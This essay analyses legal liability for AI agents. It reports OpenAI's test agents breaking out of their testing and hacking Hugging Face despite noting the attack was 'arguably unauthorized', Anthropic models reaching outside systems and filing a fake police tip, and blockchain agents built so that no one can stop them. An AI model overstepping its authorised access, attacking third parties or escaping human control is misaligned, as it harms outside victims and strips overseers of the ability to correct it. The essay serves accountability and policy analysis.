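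A prosecutor might also argue wilful blindness, which lets a court treat someone as knowing a fact that they took care not to learn. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the person must believe that the fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff apparently saw the warning signs but misunderstood them or failed to pass them on, which is careless but isn't deliberate avoidance.

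Some of the agents wrote that they were doing something wrong. One noted while attacking Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized", but continued because the attack might achieve its goal. Others refused to take part. These notes are more useful as evidence of what OpenAI could have found out by reading them than as evidence of guilt. A similar note in a human hacker's diary would be strong evidence of guilt, but an agent is not a person who can be guilty, and the rule that lets a court treat an employee's knowledge as the employer's does not obviously apply to software.

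Hugging Face could sue under the same Act, but it would have to show that OpenAI had violated the Act, so it would face the same problem of proving intent. The Act also expressly bars civil claims for negligent software design. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order directing prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking with AI, which may lead to more prosecutions but cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

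### Negligence and trespass to chattels

Negligence does not require intent, and Hugging Face would have plenty of evidence of carelessness. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had deliberately left the usual safeguards off to measure the most that the models could do. That is a good reason to stop a model from refusing hacking tasks during the test, but OpenAI could still have monitored the models, since a monitor can read an agent's reasoning without changing its score. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

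California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack on this scale. A jury might not believe that, given the warnings since May.

Hugging Face's greater difficulty would be that its losses may count as purely financial. California usually bars negligence claims for such losses. In 2019 its Supreme Court applied that bar to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove people out of the area, even though it was clear who had caused the leak. Unlike the bZx users, Hugging Face had no special relationship with the activity that harmed it. It could argue that the agents damaged its property by taking over and altering its servers, but courts disagree about whether interfering with data or software counts as property damage.

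An older claim, trespass to chattels, covers interference with someone else's movable property. Courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent emails criticising the company to thousands of its staff. California's Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. Hugging Face could probably show damage or impairment, because the intruders ran their own programs on its servers.

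But trespass to chattels is an intentional wrong. The defendant need not intend harm, but must intend to interfere with the property. Hamidi meant to send every email. Courts sometimes transfer a defendant's intention from one victim to another, as when someone throws a stone at one person and hits somebody else. That would not help Hugging Face much, because OpenAI's original target was its own practice software. OpenAI had a right to attack that software, so there was no wrongful intention to transfer.

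### Abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out has to pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable without proof that he had been careless, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to cause harm if it escaped. American courts now apply the rule mainly to activities like blasting.

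Many courts look at six factors from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether the place suits it, and how the activity's value compares with its dangers. Testing a model skilled at hacking with its safeguards off is uncommon, but it has considerable value because developers need such tests to decide which safeguards a model requires.

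OpenAI's best argument against strict liability would be that ordinary monitoring would have caught the agents in time, so the activity isn't dangerous enough to justify it. But OpenAI could hardly argue this without helping Hugging Face prove negligence, because OpenAI did not use that monitoring. If OpenAI argued instead that no reasonable precaution would have worked, it would strengthen the case for strict liability. A defendant may argue both in the alternative, but a jury would probably notice that the two arguments conflict.

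However, the rule generally covers only harm to people, land and physical belongings, so Hugging Face would again have to show that its servers had suffered more than financial harm. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked Congress to go further and make developers and deployers strictly liable when an agent's cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury. His proposal might cover an attack on a hospital, but it would not cover the one on Hugging Face.

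### Who has sued

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for details of the attack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The two companies have not announced a settlement. They work together, and OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its models for defence, which may make a lawsuit less attractive.

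Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, filed the first suit on 29 September 2026. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*) and wants a California court to prevent further attacks. The group also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of hand and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, so its theory does not rest on control alone. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

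California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also claims that the danger from the tests created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

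Knowledge may still matter for the nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. That may be why the state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models without enough safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Earlier incidents would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

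An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is partly true. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A court would probably find it easier to identify the human mistake at Anthropic than at OpenAI, whose agents had to break out. But the spokesperson's point could hurt OpenAI in court, because the problem is more foreseeable if every laboratory knows about it.

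Two of the three organisations had not noticed Anthropic's models until Anthropic told them. Victims cannot sue over an intrusion they don't know about, so liability depends a good deal on whether developers report what their agents have done.

The state is asking for court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents, the two entities would together owe at most $400,000. If it counted each misled user and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. The penalties would go to public bodies, and Hugging Face would still have to bring its own claim for its losses. No court had ruled on either suit by early December.

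### The administration's position and the gap in current law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules. In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences for companies that fail to do so.

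A good argument for relying on courts is that judges can adapt old principles to new facts without having to predict every way an agent could go wrong. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm made this point to a Senate subcommittee in September and called the common law "flexible and adaptable". But he warned that hacking laws may fail because legislators wrote the intent requirements in those laws for humans, and he asked Congress for strict liability.

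Bessent's description does not quite match the law he wants to rely on. Under current law, creators are usually liable for what they build only if somebody can prove that they were careless or that their product was defective. Even then, a victim may recover nothing for purely financial losses. Making creators liable without these limits would be a considerable change.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something for which a person could go to prison, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". For example, Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Knowingly making a false report is a crime in most of the United States, but if nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, nobody there had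 the knowledge that the crime requires. A negligence claim might also fail, because the police may have suffered no loss that the law recognises.

Because vicarious liability does not extend to software, the victim has to show that the company itself was at fault. The gap is therefore widest when the company took every reasonable precaution. OpenAI's own account suggests that it was careless, so a better example of Weil's point would perhaps be a developer that monitored its agents properly and fixed every known weakness, but whose agents still got into somebody else's database.

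People are not normally liable for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented, and the victim has to bear the loss or insure against it. This is an argument against making a careful company pay, but it is less persuasive when the company creates an unusual risk for its own benefit and the victim, like Hugging Face in OpenAI's test, did not choose to take part.

### Three proposals for closing the gap

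Three proposals in Congress would fill the gap in different ways. None is law.

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

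The standard for operators is less clear. 葉 describes it as knowing that the agent will recklessly cause hacking damage, whereas Hawley earlier described liability for reckless deployment. An operator who knows that an agent will hack is already close to breaking existing law, but one who ignores an obvious risk may not be, so only Hawley's version would close much of the gap.

The developers' clause would change more. Any strong coding model can probably hack to some extent, so a developer could seldom claim not to know that its model could. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI had effective safeguards for its public products but did not apply them to the test, which would be hard to defend as reasonable. If a developer had been careful, it would have a defence, and Hugging Face would recover nothing from that developer. The clause is also unusually strict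 for a criminal law, because prosecutors can rarely convict someone for what they should have known. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October, would remove the defence of reasonable care. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had been careful. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft's purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue. Under the draft, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, but would not need to present the history of missed warnings.

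The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That wording fits the Hugging Face attack well, because the lack of intent that protects OpenAI under the hacking law would be part of the reason for holding it liable. It might fit other cases badly. If a criminal uses a model to steal, the criminal intends the theft, and lawyers would argue about whose intention counts.

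| Proposal | Who would be liable | What somebody would have to prove | Main defence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Whoever runs the agent | Hacking damage, and that the operator knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it | The operator had no reason to expect hacking |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | The agent's developer | Hacking, a developer who knew or should have known that the agent could do it, and a lack of reasonable safeguards | The safeguards were reasonable |
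| CLAIM Act | Developers | That the developer's AI caused the harm | Something else caused the harm |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | That the model harmed a third party by doing something unintended | The action was intended; possibly reasonable care |

Other bills that followed the attack deal with different problems. One would require developers to be able to shut down their most advanced models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would let consumers send agents to shop for them on large platforms and impose duties of care and loyalty on the agents' providers. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the Act does not settle who bears the loss when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised.

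All three liability proposals are easy to apply to OpenAI because it filled every role. Several parties shared those roles for the trading agent, and the proposals would treat them differently. The Hawley-Murphy bill would not apply, since the agent made bad trades and did not hack anyone. Under the other two, the outsiders who lost $5 million might be able to sue the model provider, the small software firm or both, depending on who counts as a developer and whether the final text covers financial losses. Neither of those two would make the company that gave the agent its signing key and left it unsupervised on a Sunday pay, because that company is not a developer.

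## Agents whose keys no person holds

OpenAI could at least switch off the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Some people who launch agents on blockchains say they have deliberately given up that ability. They call their agents "sovereign", meaning no person holds the key to the agent's wallet and no company can shut it down. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that blockchain-based agents had a combined market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. It is much less clear how many of these agents really lack a controller. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns that merging agents with cryptocurrency could make some agents unstoppable, but also notes that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

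### What a sealed key changes

Whoever deploys an agent normally has a copy of its signing key and can take back the money it controls. With a sealed key, the agent's software creates the key inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. The processor can issue a certificate showing which program is running inside. If that program's code is public, outsiders can check that it never reveals the key.

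The certificate proves only that a particular program ran. As Allen and colleagues explain, it can show that information came from a chosen source, but not that the source was right. An agent could make terrible trades while its program ran as published. The hardware's protection can also be broken. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine.

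Sealing the key does not by itself settle who controls the agent, because the program inside can use the key to sign anything. A launcher who can install a new version of the program that uses the same key can move the money without ever seeing the key. Control therefore depends partly on who can approve a new version.

A host who cannot see into the sealed area can still unplug the machine, so some launchers use marketplaces where many independent owners rent out computers and no single owner can end the service. Token holders may be able to change the rules by vote, in which case they might be liable as partners. The rules may also be impossible for anyone to change, as with Tornado Cash's pools.

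### Truth Terminal and its human operator

Truth Terminal, the most famous supposedly independent agent, always had a controller. The researcher Andy Ayrey built the chatbot on Llama, a model whose weights Meta publishes, and connected it to an X account. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. On 10 October, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, someone else launched GOAT, a joke token inspired by the chatbot's posts. Truth Terminal endorsed the token, its own allocation was soon worth more than $1 million, and people began calling the chatbot the first AI millionaire.

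Ayrey's own statements are more modest. He posted on X that the wallet "is managed by me" and would go to a trust or similar entity, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He also said that Truth Terminal wrote all its own posts and that he did not insert messages into its prompts. But in the CIP interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described choosing among branches of the model's output and steering towards the more novel ones. Blockworks reports that he also approved the posts before they went out. These accounts are compatible if the model wrote the posts and Ayrey edited them. If so, a court applying *Janus* could well have treated the posts as Ayrey's.

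Ayrey also had a lot of influence over the model. He trained it further on his own material, and the Andreessen grant was meant to cover hardware, more training and a stipend for him, according to Daily Dot. He did not create GOAT, but other people had given him 1.25 million of the tokens, worth about $490,000 in late October. He said he had not traded them since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for trading to be fair.

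Buyers cared whether a person was involved. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that on 20 October Truth Terminal misspelled "groups", some followers took the error as a sign that a person was writing, and GOAT lost nearly 60% of its value. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X. The price partly recovered, but the drop shows that anyone who owns an agent's token has a financial reason to exaggerate the agent's independence.

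By early 2025 a foundation was managing the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* describes this arrangement as temporary, with the aim of eventually making Truth Terminal autonomous. In January, Ayrey and a financial committee accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for some of its Fartcoin, another joke token. Because people decided what to sell and on what terms, anyone harmed by the sale could easily have identified someone to sue.

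### Freysa and Spore.fun

In the game Freysa, which began in November 2024, players paid to send messages to an agent instructed never to release the prize fund it guarded. One player won about $47,000 by talking it into releasing the money. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) treats the agent as sovereign within that narrow domain, because people could override its decisions about the fund only by persuading it.

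But the people who ran the game had written those rules. Hu and Rong do not establish who had the administrator keys, who paid for the model or who profited from the token. Without those facts, it is hard to tell whether Freysa's makers were unable to step in or had only promised not to. This matters a lot for liability, since someone who has only promised not to intervene can break that promise to prevent a loss.

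Spore.fun comes much closer to the claim. According to Hu and Rong, its agents' keys are in sealed areas on machines in Phala Network, a marketplace for rented computers, and smart contracts on the Solana blockchain coordinate the agents. Hu and Rong (2026) add in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that each agent issues its own token and pays for its own computing. When the token's total value passes a threshold, the agent creates another agent, with random changes to traits such as posting frequency and prompt style. They count five generations so far and say that even the people who launched the agents cannot look inside them, seize their money or stop them.

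If Hu and Rong's account of Spore.fun is right, no person has the keys or can edit a running agent's instructions. But people built the platform, launched the first agents and bought the tokens that pay for the computing. An agent that posts on a social network also needs the network to keep its account open. Hu and Rong's account is the main evidence for Spore.fun's independence. To confirm it, an outsider would have to check the processors' certificates and find out whether anyone can approve a new version of the program.

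### The argument that responsibility diffuses

Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the systems an agent runs on resist intervention. An agent is harder to stop if its hosting is widely distributed, its key is sealed, its code cannot change, changes to its rules need broad agreement, and it has enough money to keep running. Hardness is separate from autonomy. An agent on an ordinary cloud server may work unsupervised for weeks and still be easy to switch off, and a simple program with no AI in it can be nearly impossible to stop.

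They define a sovereign agent as one that no single party can override. This definition is easier to meet than it sounds because it overlooks control that several parties hold jointly. The trading agent's wallet would partly meet it, even though two key holders could have agreed by phone to freeze the wallet. The CLARITY Act's phrase "unilateral authority" has the same weakness.

They mainly argue that responsibility diffuses as hardness increases. They go through the layers of infrastructure, find a good excuse at each one, and conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" by the top. A cable company carries data without knowing what is in it. The computers that confirm blockchain transactions process every valid one, and their owners may lose money by refusing any. A host cannot see what is running in the sealed area, because the chip maker designed it that way. The agent at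 the top is not a legal person.

This seems largely right about the suppliers, since it would be strange to make a cable company pay for an agent's bad trades. But the person who launched the agent isn't in any of these layers. Hu and Rong say elsewhere that the original developer may have no continuing control. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the decision to launch should stop counting toward responsibility.

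Their later paper distinguishes an accountability gap, in which nobody can identify a responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, in which an identifiable person cannot stop the system. Tornado Cash had an incapacitation gap, since Alexey Pertsev's prison sentence had no effect on the pools.

Hu and Rong conclude that ordinary regulation fails if either gap exists, because it works by telling somebody what to do. But only the first gap is a serious obstacle to compensation, since the outsiders who lost $5 million need a defendant who can pay, whether or not that defendant can stop the agent.

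Hu and Rong also argue that deterrence fails, because the threat of prison did not stop Tornado Cash from running. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the threat is meant to deter developers who have not yet launched such a program.

### Launching as the responsible act

The opposing view is that the launcher should answer for the launch. Whoever starts an agent chooses its goal, gives it money and decides whether anyone will be able to stop it. On this view, giving up control does not excuse the launcher, because it was the launcher's own choice.

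Older cases often follow this reasoning. The mill owner in *Rylands* could not retrieve the water and Robert Morris could not recall his program, but the courts held both responsible. The Dutch court that convicted Pertsev reasoned similarly.

Hu and Rong are closer to this view than you would expect from their main argument. They say that if nobody can intervene after launch, the choices made before it matter more. They also mention "moral entanglement", the philosopher Trystan Goetze's idea, under which people can be responsible for what an agent later does even if they don't direct it day to day.

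In a negligence case, victims could argue that launching an agent that handles millions of dollars, with no way to pause it, was careless. The launcher might reply that keys are dangerous too, citing the bZx theft. But a key that can only pause an agent is of little use to a thief. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a victim whose loss the directive covers could argue that the missing off switch was a defect present from the start.

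One difficulty with this view is that it needs a clear line between writing software and launching it. Someone who publishes an agent's code and never runs it is in much the same position as Uniswap's developers, unlike someone who starts a copy, funds it and gives it a goal. In a project like Spore.fun, the line is harder to draw after the first generation, because no person launches the later agents. Whoever launched the first agent, knowing it would reproduce with random changes, arguably should have expected some of its descendants to behave badly. That is reasonable for a second generation, but it might leave one person liable for thousands of agents decades later.

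Anonymity is a more practical problem. A launcher who used a false name and funded the agent carefully may be impossible to find, which would leave a real accountability gap. But the initial money often comes from an exchange that has checked the customer's identity, so a blockchain address does not always hide its owner for long.

### Who could still act in time

If the company had given the trading agent a sealed key and a wallet with no pause function, and had spread the hosting over many machines, several parties would still have had some influence over the agent. Few of them could have used it within the six hours that the bad trades lasted.

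| Party | What it could do | Could it act within six hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Cut off a rented model; nothing if the agent runs published weights | Yes, if it knew which customer was behind the agent |
| Chip maker | Stop vouching for a type of processor, at the expense of every customer who uses it | No; an agent already running could carry on |
| Hosts | Unplug their own machines | Yes if there are only a few; unlikely if there are hundreds |
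| Funders and token buyers | Stop supplying money | No, unless the agent has no savings |
| Exchanges | Refuse to trade the token, or freeze money sent to them | Perhaps, but only for money that reaches them |
| Issuers of dollar-linked tokens | Freeze tokens in the agent's wallet, if they kept that power | Perhaps, if somebody alerts them quickly |
| Operators of the blockchain | Agree to block or reverse transactions | No |

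A blockchain's operators and users can reach agreement, but slowly. In 2016, after a thief drained an early investment fund called The DAO, most of the Ethereum community agreed to reverse the theft, but the process took about a month.

The model provider is probably the most useful of these parties when the agent rents its model, because it can stop the agent without disrupting anyone else's business. Even then, somebody has to notice the problem and work out whose model the agent is using. If the agent runs on published weights, the best remaining options are usually the businesses that handle the money. Hu and Rong report research showing that sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced its use because intermediaries complied, even though the pools kept working and nobody could change their software.

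A party with influence over an agent does not necessarily owe compensation. An exchange that has never heard of the agent does nothing wrong by trading the agent's token. Its conduct would be much harder to defend if it kept converting stolen money into dollars after a clear warning.

### Registration

One substitute for a controller is a register of agents. A proposed Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, would provide public records of an agent's identity, its reputation and other parties' checks on its work. Another, ERC-8126, would give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 standards written specifically for agents were final, though they note that people often use draft standards.

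The main objection is that an entry in such a register may identify a wallet without identifying anybody who can pay. If agents can register themselves, a badly behaved one can abandon its record and start again under a new name. Registration helps more if it names a human sponsor and if exchanges refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but it then works mainly because of the sponsor.

*The Agent Economy* proposes that agents could pledge their reputation as collateral for loans. An agent with a bad reputation may lose future customers, but a lender cannot sell the agent's reputation to recover the money, and an injured stranger would get nothing from it.

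### Deposits and insurance

*The Agent Economy* compares three ways to pay victims. A human sponsor could be fully liable, an insurer could pay and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, or the agent could lock up a deposit that victims can claim. It recommends starting with sponsor liability and gradually relying more on insurance and deposits.

A clear advantage of a deposit is that the money is there before anything goes wrong, but a deposit large enough to be useful is expensive. The trading agent could spend $6 million a day, so covering its worst day would take a $6 million deposit. If that money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, locking it up costs $300,000 a year. If the agent loses $6 million once in a hundred years on average, the expected loss is only $60,000 a year, so an insurer that covers many agents could probably charge much less than $300,000 a year. A $500,000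 deposit would be cheaper, but the outsiders who lost $5 million would get back only a tenth of that.

If the deposit were in the agent's own token, it would probably lose value just when victims needed it. A 60% drop would shrink a $5 million deposit to $2 million, and GOAT fell by nearly that much because of a typing mistake.

People would also have to decide when to pay claims, because a smart contract can detect that a trade took place but not whether it wronged anyone. An insurer would have to price cover for an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict, and might well require a way to stop the agent as a condition of cover. *The Agent Economy* itself suggests emergency pauses run by "designated safety entities". These would be sensible, but anyone who could use the pause would be a controller.

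### A company for the agent

A legal entity gives victims somebody to sue. Truth Terminal's foundation is one example, and in 2026 the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel and colleagues proposed another, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would operate. Hu and Rong accept that this would close the accountability gap, but they object that punishing the owners would not stop the agent, and that the owners might take the blame for a system they cannot alter.

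The second objection is less convincing when the owners joined voluntarily and expect to profit. Investors in ordinary companies also risk money on decisions they do not make, and limited liability normally caps what they can lose. The bigger worry for victims is that the company might have no money to compensate them, as with any legal wrapper that nobody has funded.

A company that belongs to the agent would be harder to arrange, since an agent cannot legally own anything. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may allow software to run a limited-liability company that has no members. But many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and a court might not accept an arrangement designed to avoid having an owner.

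With either kind of company, a sealed key could also prevent victims from being paid. A court could rule that the money in the agent's wallet belongs to the company and order the company to pay them, but nobody could carry out the order unless the program was built to allow it. The company could solve this by giving a director the power to pay court judgments from the wallet, but the director would then have some control over the agent's money.

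## Which allocation makes deployment safer

A director with the power to pay judgments from an agent's wallet might end up liable for what the agent does, so a sensible director might refuse it. Liability rules therefore affect which precautions people take before an accident and whether anyone keeps the ability to step in, as well as who pays afterward. Two ideas from the economics of accidents, the least-cost avoider and the judgment-proof problem, are useful here.

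### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply pay for it. A Federalist Society video calls this party the least-cost avoider, among other names. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) instead asks who is best placed to compare the two costs and act on the comparison. The difference matters for AI agents because a party might have a cheap precaution available without knowing that anybody needs it.

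Suppose the trading agent has a 4% chance each year of costing outsiders $5 million, an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The company that deployed the agent could put a tight spending cap on the wallet, which would cut any loss to a quarter of its size and cost the company $20,000 a year, mostly in missed trades. The model provider could spend $60,000 a year testing and retraining the model to halve the chance of a loss. The provider's cost stays the same however many companies use the model, because the work improves every copy.

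| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions and expected harm, one deployment | The same for 100 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Cap only | $70,000 | $7 million |
| Provider's work only | $160,000 | $10.06 million |
| Both | $105,000 | $4.56 million |

For a single deployment, the cap alone is best, because once it is in place, the provider's $60,000 of work would prevent only another $25,000 of expected harm. The provider's work becomes worthwhile at three deployments. Across 100, it prevents $2.5 million of expected harm, so both parties should pay for their precautions. An agent may therefore have no single least-cost avoider, and the best allocation can change as the model is deployed more widely.

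Strict liability and negligence should lead to the same precautions, at least for a company with plenty of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) explains that under either rule, a rational defendant will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The company would therefore buy the cap in both cases. The remaining $50,000 of expected harm would fall on the company under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

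That can affect whether the company runs the agent at all. If the agent earned $60,000 a year before these costs, running it would lose $10,000 overall, since the cap costs $20,000 and the remaining harm $50,000. A company liable only for negligence would still run it, because it would pay only for the cap and keep $40,000.

### Deployers who cannot pay

All of this assumes that the company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that people treat any liability beyond their assets as if it did not exist. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

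If the trading agent's deployer is worth only $100,000, it expects to lose $4,000 a year under strict liability. The cap costs $20,000 and saves it nothing, because the cap removes only a part of the loss that the deployer would never pay, and the remaining $1.25 million would still bankrupt it. Paying for the provider's work would cost $60,000 and save it $2,000 a year, so the deployer buys neither.

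Shavell also found that negligence gives poorer defendants a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because someone who takes proper care under negligence escapes liability completely. If courts treated the cap as proper care, it would be worth buying for any deployer with more than $500,000. Under strict liability, the deployer would need more than $1.75 million, because it would still be liable for accidents after buying the cap. Strict liability would therefore lead fewer small companies to take this precaution. The deployer with $100,000 would not buy the cap under either rule.

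A rich defendant can cause much the same problem by being hard to find. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* treats this "disappearing defendant" alongside the judgment-proof one. Someone who launches an agent anonymously and expects victims to trace them only one time in ten would save $15,000 a year in expected liability by adding the cap. Because the cap costs more than that, liability alone would not give them a financial reason to add it, however rich they are.

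### Why a key holder might destroy the key

Making people liable because they can stop an agent can also give them a reason to give up that ability. Leave the cap aside, and suppose somebody has a pause key that halves the trading agent's expected harm to $100,000 a year. If the law makes whoever can stop the agent liable for the remaining harm, the holder can save $100,000 a year by destroying the key. Victims would then be $200,000 a year worse off, because the expected harm would double to $200,000 and they would no longer be compensated for any of it.

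No existing law is quite this crude, but several rules from earlier sections also reward people for being unable to intervene, including the Tornado Cash ruling and the CLARITY Act's protection for non-controlling developers. The table compares what the key holder would expect to pay each year under different rules.

| Rule | If the holder keeps the key | If the holder destroys it |
|---|---|---|
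| Liability follows control | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Liability follows control, with a 50% discount for careful holders | $50,000 | Nothing |
| Whoever launched the agent is liable, with or without a key | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| A careful holder owes nothing, but a launcher who gives up control owes everything | Nothing | $200,000 |

A discount for careful holders does not solve the problem by itself. Halving a $100,000 liability still leaves a holder who keeps control owing $50,000, while one who gives it up owes nothing. The discount encourages holders to keep control only if giving it up is expensive.

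If liability is fixed at release, a launcher who destroys the key stays liable and faces twice the bill of one who keeps it, so keeping the key is worth $100,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes something similar for published model weights, which nobody can recall. Under its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, a developer that releases a frontier model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. This would give the developer a reason to think hard before releasing them. But people could keep running the model after five years, and the rule would do little to deter a launcher who is poor or anonymous.

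The last rule in the table resembles negligence and treats keeping a working pause key as part of proper care. It gives the strongest incentive to keep the key, though victims bear the remaining $100,000. It seems most suitable for the three people who hold the trading agent's pause keys, since they earn nothing from the agent and no sensible person would volunteer to be liable for its mistakes. The company, by contrast, launched the agent and takes a share of the profits. If the company were liable whether or not anybody could pause the agent, and the key holders were liable only for their own carelessness, everyone would have a reason to keep the keys.

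#### A duty to keep control

The law could also require someone to keep the ability to stop an agent. Calabresi's article *Optimal Deterrence and Accidents* suggests that the law should compel a precaution when it is certainly worthwhile, and when that is uncertain, use liability to give an incentive to whoever is best placed to decide. A pause key is inexpensive and nearly always worth having, so it is a good candidate for compulsion. A legislator would find it much harder to judge how much retraining a model needs.

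Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a duty in July 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which has not passed, would require a large AI company to keep the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off particular accounts and shut the system down. The company would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after such an incident. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it disobeyed an emergency order.

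For a company the bill covers, the penalty easily outweighs any saving from giving up control. But the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The trading agent's model provider might qualify, but the company that deployed the agent and the small software firm would not, so they could still destroy every key they had without facing the penalty.

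The bill may not cover published weights either. It applies only to companies that offer their systems to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. A developer that only posts its weights for download arguably does none of these. However, the department could update the definition every year and would have to consider how companies release weights.

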